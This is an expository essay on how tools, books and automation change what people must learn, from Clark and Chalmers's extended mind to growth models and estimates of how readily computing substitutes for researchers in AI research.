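Writing, libraries and search engines reduce how much people have to remember, but users still have to know that the information exists, how to find it, and enough of the subject to understand it. For example, a surgical textbook is of little use to someone who doesn't know basic anatomy.

How much is worth memorising depends on how quickly people can look things up. Suppose a fact takes 60 seconds to learn and ten seconds to look up. Anyone who needs it more than six times saves time by learning it. If a search engine cuts the look-up to two seconds, the threshold rises to 30 times. Faster tools therefore leave people with less to memorise. They help most with facts that people rarely need, such as the diet of a particular beetle, and much less with those they need all the time, such as the words of a language. A Finnish speaker may say a hundred words a minute in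 conversation, but someone who spent ten seconds looking up each word could say only six.

People also have to think to look something up. Mathematicians may notice that a theorem they remember solves a new problem, but they have no reason to search for one they have never heard of. And owning a book doesn't let a person pack more into each of the four or so items in working memory, as studying it does.

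In *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991), the psychologist Merlin Donald treats stored symbols as the last stage in the history of the human mind. In his account, early humans first learned to communicate and teach by mime, and later humans developed spoken language. Both steps needed changes in the brain. People then began to store symbols outside their heads, in pictures, in writing and eventually in libraries, and Donald argues that this changed how human memory works without any change in biology. He calls a memory in the brain an engram and a record outside it an exogram. An exogram can outlast the person who made it and grow to any length. People can also lay it out in front of them, compare its parts and correct it, which is hard to do with a long argument held in the head.

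Donald's theory fits the fact that technology sped up while the brain stayed much the same. But writing appeared along with farming, cities and larger populations, so the history doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from writing.

### Carrying out steps

Someone with a calculator can divide without knowing long division, but still needs to know when a problem calls for division, which number to divide by which, and roughly how large the answer should be, or they won't notice a misplaced decimal point. Statistical software can fit a straight line to ten thousand measurements in under a second, and the user doesn't have to know the arithmetic. But it will also fit a straight line to measurements that follow a curve, so the user still has to learn when the method applies.

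Such tools often leave people the harder part of a subject, which people have usually learned by practising the part that the machine now does. How much training time a tool saves depends a good deal on whether they can learn the harder part some other way.

### Containing knowledge the user lacks

In the 1870s the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how a microscope forms an image, and the Zeiss company built microscopes to his calculations instead of relying on trial and error. A biologist who bought one benefited from Abbe's mathematics without learning any of it. She still had to learn to prepare a specimen, focus, and tell a cell from an air bubble.

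Although Benjamin Jones is right that people can hand over a machine but not their skill, the machine lets others use some of what that skill achieved. Suppose a thousand engineers each study for ten years to design good microscopes, and without those microscopes a million biologists would each have needed to study optics for a year. The engineers' 10,000 years of study would then save the biologists a million years.

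A computer contains far more knowledge than any of its users or makers has. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, describes the layers of this knowledge. A programmer can explain how a program breaks down into simple commands, a machine designer how the hardware units carry out the commands, a logic designer how networks of switches make up the units, and a circuit engineer how transistors make up the switches. Physicists can explain what lies below that, until the explanations run out. A person can type a letter on the computer without knowing any of this.

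People who use a laptop to invent something can also skip most of the steps they would have to learn in Mesoudi's model. The knowledge embodied in a tool reduces how much the fields that use it have to learn, but not the field that improves it. Anyone who wants to make a better microscope has to learn optics first, and there is more optics to learn than there was in Abbe's day.

### Navigating a ship

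The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how these kinds of tool work together on the bridge of a US Navy ship. When the ship was near land, the navigation team worked out its position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the bridge sighted landmarks through a telescope with a compass scale and called in the directions. Another sailor wrote the numbers in a log, and a plotter drew each direction as a line on the chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. If three lines formed a large triangle instead of meeting at a point, somebody had made a mistake.

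Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats a ship's navigation team and its instruments as a single system that computes the ship's position, because nobody on the bridge does the whole calculation and much of it was done long before, when surveyors measured the coast and printed the chart. He argues that such a system has abilities that nobody could predict from those of its members, and that the gradual improvement of charts and instruments over centuries is itself a form of thinking.

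*The technology of team navigation*, as summarised on AcaWiki, uses the task of finding a ship's speed to show how a tool changes what a person must know. Suppose the ship has covered 1,500 yards in three minutes.

| Method | What the navigator must know | What the navigator does |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Speed is distance divided by time; a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards | Converts to 0.75 miles and 0.05 hours, and divides to get 15 knots |
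| Nautical slide rule | Which scales show distance, time and speed | Lines up 1,500 yards with 3 minutes and reads off 15 |
| Three-minute rule | Drop the last two digits of the distance covered in three minutes | Turns 1,500 into 15 |

The three-minute rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. Dividing the distance by 2,000 and multiplying by 20 is the same as dividing by 100. A sailor can learn the rule in a few seconds and apply it in his head, but it fails if the interval is four minutes. The slide rule works for any interval, and algebra also works for problems that have nothing to do with ships. Each shortcut takes less learning than algebra but applies to fewer problems, and somebody who understood the algebra had to find the shortcut.

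The team also reduced the time lost to training by letting beginners work while they learned. Newcomers took simple jobs such as sighting landmarks, and later moved on to the log and the chart. Senior people had done the junior jobs themselves, so they could spot the newcomers' errors. Beginners were therefore useful long before they understood the whole task, unlike the innovators in Jones's model, who train before they start work. This was possible only because the ship had many routine tasks.

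### Engelbart's trained human

Engelbart wanted to use computers to make people better at solving complex problems, but he did not expect to raise their inborn intelligence. He argued for improving the system formed by a person and their tools, language, methods and training. He thought that even a powerful tool does little for someone who has not learned to use it, and that people learn only in small steps, each depending on the ones before.

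Engelbart's example of a new tool was an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts when the writer ran a pen-like sensor over them. At first it would just save typing. Then writers might put down ideas in any order and rearrange them later, keep more notes because they were easy to reuse, and take on more complicated arguments. Engelbart believed most of the gain would come from these changes in method. He also expected people to change their habits only gradually unless someone studied how to speed up the process.

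Engelbart ran a small test of a worse tool by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, less precise and more tiring, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. He asked how a civilisation would have developed if every pen had been that heavy, and suggested that long calculations and carefully reasoned arguments would have been rarer. The test illustrates how people with identical brains could have had a very different history with worse writing tools, but it measured only handwriting, so it does not show how far clumsy tools would have held back thought.

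### Otto's notebook

Hutchins and Engelbart studied people and tools as one system because it was useful. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers make the stronger claim that a tool can literally be part of someone's mind.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Psychologists had calculated that rotating a shape mentally through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the button that rotates it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. If it is, Clark and Chalmers see no reason to exclude the button's work merely because it happens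 outside the skull.

Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

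They do not extend this to every record a person could consult. Otto's notebook counts because:

- he always has it and rarely acts without checking it
- he can get at the information easily
- he trusts what he finds there without question
- he accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. The Internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people, though they were writing when few people had Internet access on their phones.

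One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga could also lose access to her memory, if she drank too much or fell asleep, and that nobody says her beliefs disappear while she sleeps.

### The pencil that did not think

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock the argument with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician. They think Clark and Chalmers wrongly infer that a tool is part of a person's thinking from its close connection to the person. Nerves connect to muscles and make them contract, but a nerve is not part of a muscle.

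Adams and Aizawa say that deciding what belongs to a mind requires an account of what makes a process thinking. They propose that thinking involves states that have meaning in their own right. The ink in Otto's notebook means something only because English speakers have agreed what the letters stand for, whereas his thoughts do not depend on such an agreement. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains handle information by different principles from those of notebooks or DVD players. Psychologists have found regular patterns in human memory, but not in how notebooks store addresses.

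Clark answered the riddle in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* by arguing that whether a pencil can think by itself is the wrong question. A single neuron can't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it is part of a system that does. That a pencil can't think by itself therefore doesn't show that it can't be part of such a system. Aizawa replied in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) that the objection also covers processes. The heart affects how the kidneys filter blood by pumping it to them, but the filtering happens only in the kidneys.

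The philosopher Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends Clark and Chalmers. She accepts that they infer from a close two-way connection between a person and a tool that the tool is part of the thinking system. In her view this is not a fallacy, because the connection settles where the system begins and ends. She adds that a nerve and a muscle are both parts of one neuromuscular system. She also notes that the extended mind always includes a brain, so an extended process does contain states with meaning of their own. Adams and Aizawa's demand for such states excludes notebooks only if every part of a process must have them, and they don't insist on that.

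Adams and Aizawa admit that psychologists have no well-established theory of what thinking is. Until there is one, the dispute over whether tools do part of it is partly about how to use the word "thinking". Their strongest point is that human memory and paper records behave differently. Piredda answers that an animal's memory could also differ from ours and still be memory, which weakens their point but doesn't refute it.

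### Why economists need not settle this

The two sides agree about what people can do with tools. In an earlier paper, Adams and Aizawa say that people multiply with pencil and paper because it is generally faster and more reliable than doing it in their heads. An economist who wants to know whether learning slows technology needs to know how much people produce with a tool, how long they take to learn to use it, and what another copy of it costs. The answers don't depend on whether the tool is part of the mind. Separate disagreements about how to count people and tools in a growth model are also about output.

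Engelbart similarly said that work on improving people's tools need not wait for scientists to understand the mental processes involved, because researchers could try out a tool and see whether it helped.

An economist who relied on the philosophical test of whether a tool is part of someone's mind would even focus on the wrong tools. Otto's notebook passes the test partly because he had already learned what is in it, so it saves him from having to remember the address but not from having to find it out. A library book that nobody in town has read fails the test, yet it can teach its next reader something new. The records that help with the burden of knowledge are mostly ones that no one would call part of the reader's mind.

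### Cheaper books and more science

If stored knowledge helps people make discoveries, research should increase when that knowledge gets cheaper to obtain. A wartime policy in the United States made it possible to test this. In 1942 the government seized German-owned copyrights and, under the Book Republication Program, let American publishers reprint German science books exactly as they were. Each licence lasted six months, after which the government could license the book again, so no publisher had a lasting monopoly. NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018) describes a study by the economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser, who tracked English-language citations from 1920 to 1970 to 283 of these books, in chemistry and mathematics.

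In a summary quoted by Boing Boing (2018), Biasi and Moser report that prices fell by 25% and citations rose by 67%. They explain in a brief for the Cato Institute that they used Swiss books in the same fields for comparison, because Switzerland was neutral and its copyrights stayed in force. A general wartime interest in European science should have raised citations to both groups.

Publishers probably reprinted the books they expected to sell, and those might have gained citations anyway. This is less likely to be the whole explanation given where the citing scientists worked. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, found that cheaper books reached more American libraries, including poorer ones, and that citations rose most where these books arrived. Counts of new PhDs and patents that drew on the books provide similar evidence. The published version (Biasi and Moser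 2021) attributes the increase to scientists at less wealthy institutions, who could now use work that had been too expensive.

In an earlier draft, Biasi and Moser report a particularly strong effect in mathematics. That makes sense if mathematicians need little besides a book and the training to follow it, while chemists also need a laboratory.

The reprints made the knowledge cheaper to obtain, but they were in German and no easier to understand than the originals. So the study shows that many scientists who could use these books had lacked access to them, but not whether beginners reached the frontier any sooner.

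### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War had the opposite effect. It interrupted the exchange of journals between the two sides, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted those of Germany and its partners, keeping them out of conferences and international associations. The economists who studied the episode, and described it on VoxEU, already knew that papers citing the most advanced research were more likely to become influential, but this might only have meant that brilliant scientists knew and cited each other. The war offered better evidence of cause because it cut some scientists off from that research regardless of their talent.

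Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier knowledge and scientific production*, found that the flow of knowledge fell after 1914. Scientists cited recent work from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike. Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad then published fewer papers in top journals, and produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, than those who had relied on leading research from their own country. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents.

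The fall was twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1% of research as for those who relied on the top 3%, and the most prolific scientists lost the most. The comparison is fairer because all of them had lived through a war, but fields differed in how much military work they did. The boycott ended visits and letters as well as subscriptions, so some of the loss may come from lost conversations rather than lost journals.

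These scientists did worse with less to read, at least when they lost access to the best work. If reading were only a burden, they should have gained time for discoveries. The result supports the view that existing ideas help people find new ones, the effect that χ represents in Jones's model.

The importance of the top 1% of papers also suggests that a scientist can safely ignore most of the literature. This reduces the amount to read but not its growth rate, because if the number of papers grows by 5.5% a year, so does the number in the top 1%. It also helps only scientists who can tell which papers are in the top 1%.

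### When the tool takes over the practice

Access to a book leaves the reader to do the learning. A tool that carries out the steps may remove the practice through which people learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which a leading scientific journal published in 2025, tested this with an AI chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some classes practised without AI. Some used GPT-4 much as anyone could in ChatGPT, and the others used a version that gave hints but held back the answers. All the students then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results,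 here compared with the classes that had no AI:

| Tool during practice | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues report in a working paper that students used an ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and did worse once they lost access to it. Students whose chatbot gave hints solved more than twice as many problems as students without AI, but learned no more. How well people do with a tool is therefore a poor guide to how much they are learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

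The trial covered a few weeks in one school. GPT-4 often gave wrong answers to the practice problems, and current models would make far fewer mistakes, but a chatbot that is always right could still do the students' practice for them. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the research, also found that heavy reliance on chatbots can impair memory and let students skip the struggle needed to learn a skill. FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, not yet peer reviewed, that reaches a similar conclusion. The trials in which AI tutors raised test scores mostly used lessons or aids that teachers had planned, so how a tool is designed and used seems to matter more than whether it uses AI.

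Losing some unaided skill matters little if the tool is always available and later learning doesn't depend on that skill. Few people suffer because they can't extract a square root by hand. The loss matters more if the next topic builds on the skill. Suppose a tool lets people do 48% more than their own skill would allow, each topic they learn with it leaves them 17% less skilled than they would otherwise be, and each loss carries over to the next topic. After one topic they are still 23% ahead of someone who never used the tool. After two they are about level, and after three they are 15% behind. These percentages are based on test marks rather than output, so the example only illustrates how such losses could build up. If the tool did the whole job regardless of the user's skill, people would stay ahead for as long as the tool kept working. Programmers who write code with AI face the same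 choice between doing more now and building their own skill.

Hutchins saw one of these tools fail. As the ship was entering harbour, it lost the gyrocompass that gave the true direction of each landmark, and the team had to work the directions out from a magnetic compass by adding four numbers. For a landmark 40 degrees to the right of the bow, on a ship whose compass read 100 degrees, they added 3 degrees for the ship's own magnetism and 14 for the difference between magnetic and true north, which gives 157. They made mistakes, and they took a few dozen bearings to settle on an unplanned way of sharing out the sums. They managed because enough of them still knew what the gyrocompass had been doing for them.

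## People and their tools as one unit in growth models

An economist building a growth model has to decide how far people and tools can replace each other, as when the crew replaced the gyrocompass. That choice largely determines whether, in the model, people's fixed capacity to learn can hold back an economy whose tools keep improving.

### Skill that grows without limit

In one of the models in his 1988 paper, Lucas keeps technology constant and makes skill the source of growth. People divide their time between producing and learning, and:

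growth rate of skill = maximum rate × share of time spent learning

If skill can grow by at most 5% a year and people spend a fifth of their time learning, it grows by 1% a year. Raising skill by 1% takes the same effort however much a person already knows, so skill can grow indefinitely. Tools are a separate input, which people buy with part of what they produce. The stock of tools per person grows along with skill, and would level off if skill did.

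Learning limits the pace of growth here, because skill cannot grow faster than 5% a year even if everyone studied all the time, but the level of skill can keep rising indefinitely.

Lucas gets this result by choosing a particular exponent. Suppose the skill a person gains in a year is proportional to h^ζ, where *h* is the skill they already have. If ζ (zeta) is 1, skill can grow by the same percentage forever. If ζ is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time skill quadruples, so it falls towards zero however hard people study.

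People learn quickly when young and much less when old. This could mean that ζ is below 1, but Lucas notes that it could also be because older people have fewer years left to use what they learn, and so have less reason to study. He cites work by Sherwin Rosen showing that people's earnings over their careers are consistent with ζ = 1.

Those earnings cover single careers, but growth over centuries also depends on where each new generation starts. Lucas notes, in what he calls a digression, that if people learned as his formula describes but passed nothing on, a family's skill would stay constant. For it to grow, each new member must start at a level proportional to what the older members have reached.

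If a person's skill grows by 1% a year for 60 years, it ends at 1.82 times its starting level. If every child starts at 1, every generation ends at 1.82. If each child instead starts at 60% of the level its parents reached, the second generation starts at 1.09, and skill rises by 9% per generation forever. If each child starts at 55%, skill barely changes from one generation to the next.

Lucas's assumption is hard to reconcile with Benjamin Jones's starting point, that everyone is born with little knowledge. One way to defend the assumption is to read "skill" as what a person can do with the schools, books and methods around them. A child who learns algebra in modern notation starts ahead of al-Khwarizmi's pupils. But the growth then comes from better notation and teaching, which exist outside the learner and which other economists count as ideas. The other way is to suppose that children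 learn faster in proportion to what their parents knew, but Charles Jones found essentially no evidence of that.

### Skill measured in years of schooling

Charles Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, models the skill of a person who spends *s* years in school as e^(0.07s), so each extra year raises output by about 7%. In this formula, someone with no schooling has a skill of 1 in any century.

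American adults averaged about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993, a rise of 0.09 years per year. At 7% more output per hour for each year of schooling, this rise added 0.63 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which averaged 2.00%. Longer schooling therefore accounts for just under a third of growth in that period.

Schooling would have to keep lengthening by about 11 months per decade to go on adding 0.63 points to growth. After three centuries, the average person would leave school at about 45. Jones points out that people can't spend more than all their time in school. Once schooling stops lengthening, this contribution to growth ends, but output stays higher than it would have been without the extra schooling.

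In this formula a year of school counts the same in 1950 and 1993, whatever pupils learned in it. If better textbooks let pupils learn more, the gain is counted as growth in ideas. Jones's figures therefore show that more time in school cannot raise growth forever, but they do not show whether better use of that time could.

Jones also tried a version in which each person had to learn a new idea before using it. He reports that this was more complicated but led to the same result. In Nelson and Phelps's model, slow learning similarly keeps practice behind the best technology without changing the long-run growth rate.

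### Tools inside φ

The idea production function has no separate input for researchers' tools. A better microscope counts as one more idea in the stock *A*, and its effect on later biologists' work becomes part of φ. Because φ combines the help from tools with the effects of fishing out and the burden of knowledge, an estimate of φ cannot show how much the tools contribute.

Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, separate out one way in which old knowledge helps. Their formula for new ideas includes research spending, on things such as experiments and software, as well as the number of researchers. Old knowledge can make discoveries harder, but it also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on research:

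total effect = direct effect + (effect of knowledge on output × effect of research spending on ideas)

Suppose that 1% more knowledge directly lowers the flow of new ideas by 0.3%. It also raises output, and therefore research spending, by 0.7%, and each extra 1% of spending raises the flow of ideas by 0.5%. The total effect is −0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.05. Discoveries are harder to make, but people make slightly more of them because they have more equipment. So φ can be above zero even when the direct effect of knowledge is negative.

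### Machines that take over tasks

Another kind of model divides production into tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, begin with a version by the economist Joseph Zeira. People do every task until someone invents a machine for it, and from then on a machine can do it. If machines do a share α of the tasks, then:

output = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

*K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of workers, and *A* the general level of technology. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1−α), where *g* is the growth rate of *A*. If *g* is 1%, raising α from one third to two thirds doubles this growth from 1.5% to 3%, because better technology leads to more machines, and machines do more of the work when α is higher.

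This model implies that growth and the share of income going to the owners of machines should have risen as machines took over more tasks, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and colleagues respond with a model in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A hospital with unlimited free scans still needs surgeons. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with food when farming was mechanised. Spending shifts to the tasks machines cannot yet do. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income even when machines do almost all tasks, because the few human tasks are scarce and expensive.

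Automation also lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. Someone with 100 tasks and an eight-hour day has about five minutes for each. If machines take over 90 of them, the person has 48 minutes for each of the rest. Learners should likewise be able to skip the tasks that machines do and spend longer on the others, unless the others require knowing how the machines' tasks work.

### One person with more and more tools

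The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It determines how much people's fixed abilities limit the gains from a growing stock of tools. If σ is 0.5 and tools become 10% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 5% more tools per worker. If σ is 2, they use about 20% more.

Suppose the person's contribution is always 1, the amount of tools is *m*, and the two have equal weight. Their combined contribution *P* is:

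P = [½ · m^((σ−1)/σ) + ½]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula simplifies to P = 2/(1 + 1/m). With ten units of tools, this gives 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82. As *m* grows, 1/m shrinks towards zero, so *P* approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *m*. Ten units of tools give 3.16, and there is no limit.

| Elasticity | P with 10 units of tools | P with 1,000 units | Limit |
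|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.14 | 2.90 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | None |

A person who never improves therefore puts a ceiling on the output of the human-plus-tools system, but only if σ is below 1. At σ = 2 the person is hardly needed, since 1,000 units of tools alone would produce 250 units of output. At σ = 1 or below, tools alone produce nothing.

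The ceiling rises with the person's skill. If the person's contribution doubles to 2, *P* with ten units of tools rises by 83% at σ = 0.5 but only 41% at σ = 1. So if tools are poor substitutes for people, learning becomes more valuable as tools become plentiful.

Growth is not guaranteed even without a ceiling, because someone has to make the tools. Zeira's model has an elasticity of 1, yet growth stops if *A* stops improving. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, until people's savings only cover the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

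### When one number can stand for both

Treating a person and their tools as a single input, *P*, would simplify a growth model, but it works only if output depends on the two through *P* alone.

In a laboratory, results also depend on the supply of samples. With σ = 1 and equal weights, a scientist with skill 2 and tools 8 has a *P* of 4, and so does a scientist with skill 4 and tools 4. If *P* captures everything that matters about scientists and their tools, these two must get equally good results from a hundred samples and equally good results from a million. If they do equally well with a hundred but the better-equipped scientist gets better results with a million, *P* is not enough to predict what either will achieve.

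The formula for *P* must also stay the same over time, but automation changes it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which computers can do. As AI systems become able to do more of the tasks, the formula gives more weight to computers and less to people. Take σ = 0.5, one researcher, and a computer that does the work of ten. If the computer can do half of the tasks, the pair produces 3.6 times as much as the researcher would alone. If it can do four fifths of them, the pair produces 9.6 times as much, with no more researchers or computing power. An economist who had estimated the formula when the computer could do half of the tasks would badly underestimate the pair's later output.

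New kinds of work also change the formula. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises Charles Jones for assuming that production always needs the same set of tasks. If people invent new products that need different tasks, the old weights may no longer apply. Aghion and colleagues mention an earlier model in which people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones, so the share of tasks done by machines stays constant.

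Adding up people raises a similar problem. Lucas counts a worker with skill 2 as equal to two workers with skill 1. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds up AI systems more flexibly, multiplying the number of copies by capability raised to a power. If the power is 2, a system half as capable needs four times as many copies to do the same work. Enough copies can still make up for any lack of capability, whereas in Tadepalli's model no number of copies can do a task that is beyond the system.

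Whether it makes sense to treat people and their tools as one unit depends on the work. A thousand people with little training can count the trees in a forest, but they can't prove a theorem that none of them understands. Combining people and tools is therefore reasonable for routine work, or over a few years in which each worker's equipment and tasks change little. It is a poor guide to centuries of technological change, because both the tools and the tasks changed.

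### Estimates of the elasticity

Many economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines and buildings replace workers. Sebastian Gechert, Tomas Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. After they corrected for publication bias and weaknesses in method, the average was about 0.3. This suggests that the elasticity is below 1 for production in general, though it may be different for research.

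Computers may also have a low elasticity of substitution with people, or they may have a small weight in production. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. With an elasticity of 1, they would be 10,000 times more productive if people and computers had equal weights, but only about twice as productive if computers had a weight of 4%. Spending is a better test of the elasticity. As computers get cheaper, the share of income spent on them would stay constant if the elasticity were 1 and fall if it were lower.

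*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the most direct estimates for research. It compares changes in computing power per employee with changes in the price of computing relative to wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that computing power and researchers replace each other easily.

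Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growing size of AI models. A company may learn little from experiments much smaller than its best model, and the cost of experiments near that size rose faster than wages. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing instead of switching to staff. This measure gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that staff and large experiments cannot replace each other at all.

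Both estimates use only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing for most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used to train models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Aghion and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above 1 for research in general. If it were, people would not be necessary for research, and accumulating machines would be enough to make growth explode, even with no further automation. That has not happened in two centuries of accumulation. The argument is weaker for the future, since a machine that can reason may replace a researcher more easily than a microscope can.

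Much of the literature assumes a value instead of estimating one:

| Work | Inputs | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Machines and buildings; workers | 0.9 on average, 0.3 after corrections | Estimated |
| Whitfill and Wu | Computing power; staff of AI companies | 2.58 | Estimated |
| Whitfill and Wu | Large experiments; staff of AI companies | About 0 | Estimated |
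| Tadepalli | Tasks in AI research | 0.61 | Chosen for the calibration |

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between computing power and the people working on AI is exactly 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the American economy and finds that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, according to their slides for a January 2026 talk.

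These studies also measure different things. Whitfill and Wu compare thinking with the computing power that experiments use, whoever does the thinking. Tadepalli's value describes how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another. None of these studies measures how easily a tool can replace what a scientist has learned, which matters most for the argument about human learning. The evidence favours a value below 1 for most production but does not settle the value for research.

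### How the ceiling moves

A low elasticity creates a ceiling, but the ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. Tadepalli derives its height. With unlimited machine work, a person can produce at most (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what they would produce alone, where α is the share of tasks that machines can do:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
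|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |
| 100% | None | None | None |

The ceiling of 4 in the second column agrees with the earlier limit of 2, because the earlier calculation set *P* to 1 for a person with one unit of tools, who produces twice as much as a person alone.

With full automation, people aren't needed for any task, so their limited time and slow learning no longer constrain production. Even with 99% of tasks automated, the limit on what a person can produce with tools is far above what an unaided person can do. But that limit would stop rising if automation stopped at 99%.

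Aghion and colleagues work out what this does to growth in the idea production function. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks, with λ = 1, the steady growth rate of ideas becomes:

growth rate = (growth from automation + growth in the number of researchers) / (1−φ)

If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and σ = 0.5, the effect is the same as adding 2% more researchers a year, because each researcher concentrates on fewer tasks. With a fixed number of researchers, ideas then grow by 2%/0.5 = 4% a year if φ is 0.5, and by 0.67% if φ is −2. Unlike in the earlier models, growth can continue without a growing population, even though each person's capacity to learn is fixed, provided that there are enough machines and they keep taking over tasks.

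A single advance in automation has a smaller effect. If σ and φ are both below 1, it speeds up research for a while, and growth then returns to its old rate.

According to Tadepalli, growth can accelerate even without full automation if two changes happen fast enough: AI systems become able to do more research tasks, and each unit of computing power does more work. Without the gains in computing efficiency, the same computers spread their work over more tasks, and if AI can't take on more tasks, the ones left to humans hold research back. Tadepalli estimates how many times the range of tasks and the efficiency of computing each double when total research effort doubles. Growth accelerates only if both numbers are above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and growth accelerates in 49% of simulations.

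The uncertainty is large because the efficiency figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. The elasticity affects only the figure for tasks. If it were zero instead of 0.61, with all else equal, the formula would give 1.35, still above 1. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of experiments could slow research even if the condition for tasks held.

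Fully automating research does not guarantee explosive growth either. Once machines do all research, Aghion and colleagues write the number of new ideas per year as K · A^φ. If φ is above zero, the stock of ideas in the model becomes infinite in finite time. But if φ = −2 and people still make all the goods, the model settles at a constant number of new ideas a year, which is a shrinking percentage of the stock. Research no longer has to wait for people to learn, but it is still slowed by whatever else makes φ low, such as fishing out. If machines also made the goods, including more machines, growth would speed up without limit even at φ = −2.

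The pace of automation matters as much as the elasticity between tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. According to Bayesian Investor, the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper has the economy growing by 13% a year by then. The elasticity is below 1 in both projections, so the difference must come mostly from how quickly machines improve and take over tasks.

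### When knowledge is costly to check or goes out of date

In most of these models, knowledge costs nothing to keep. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, adds the growing effort of sorting good ideas from bad, including peer review, prototypes and compliance with regulations:

yearly change in knowledge = c · A^φ − κ · A^θ

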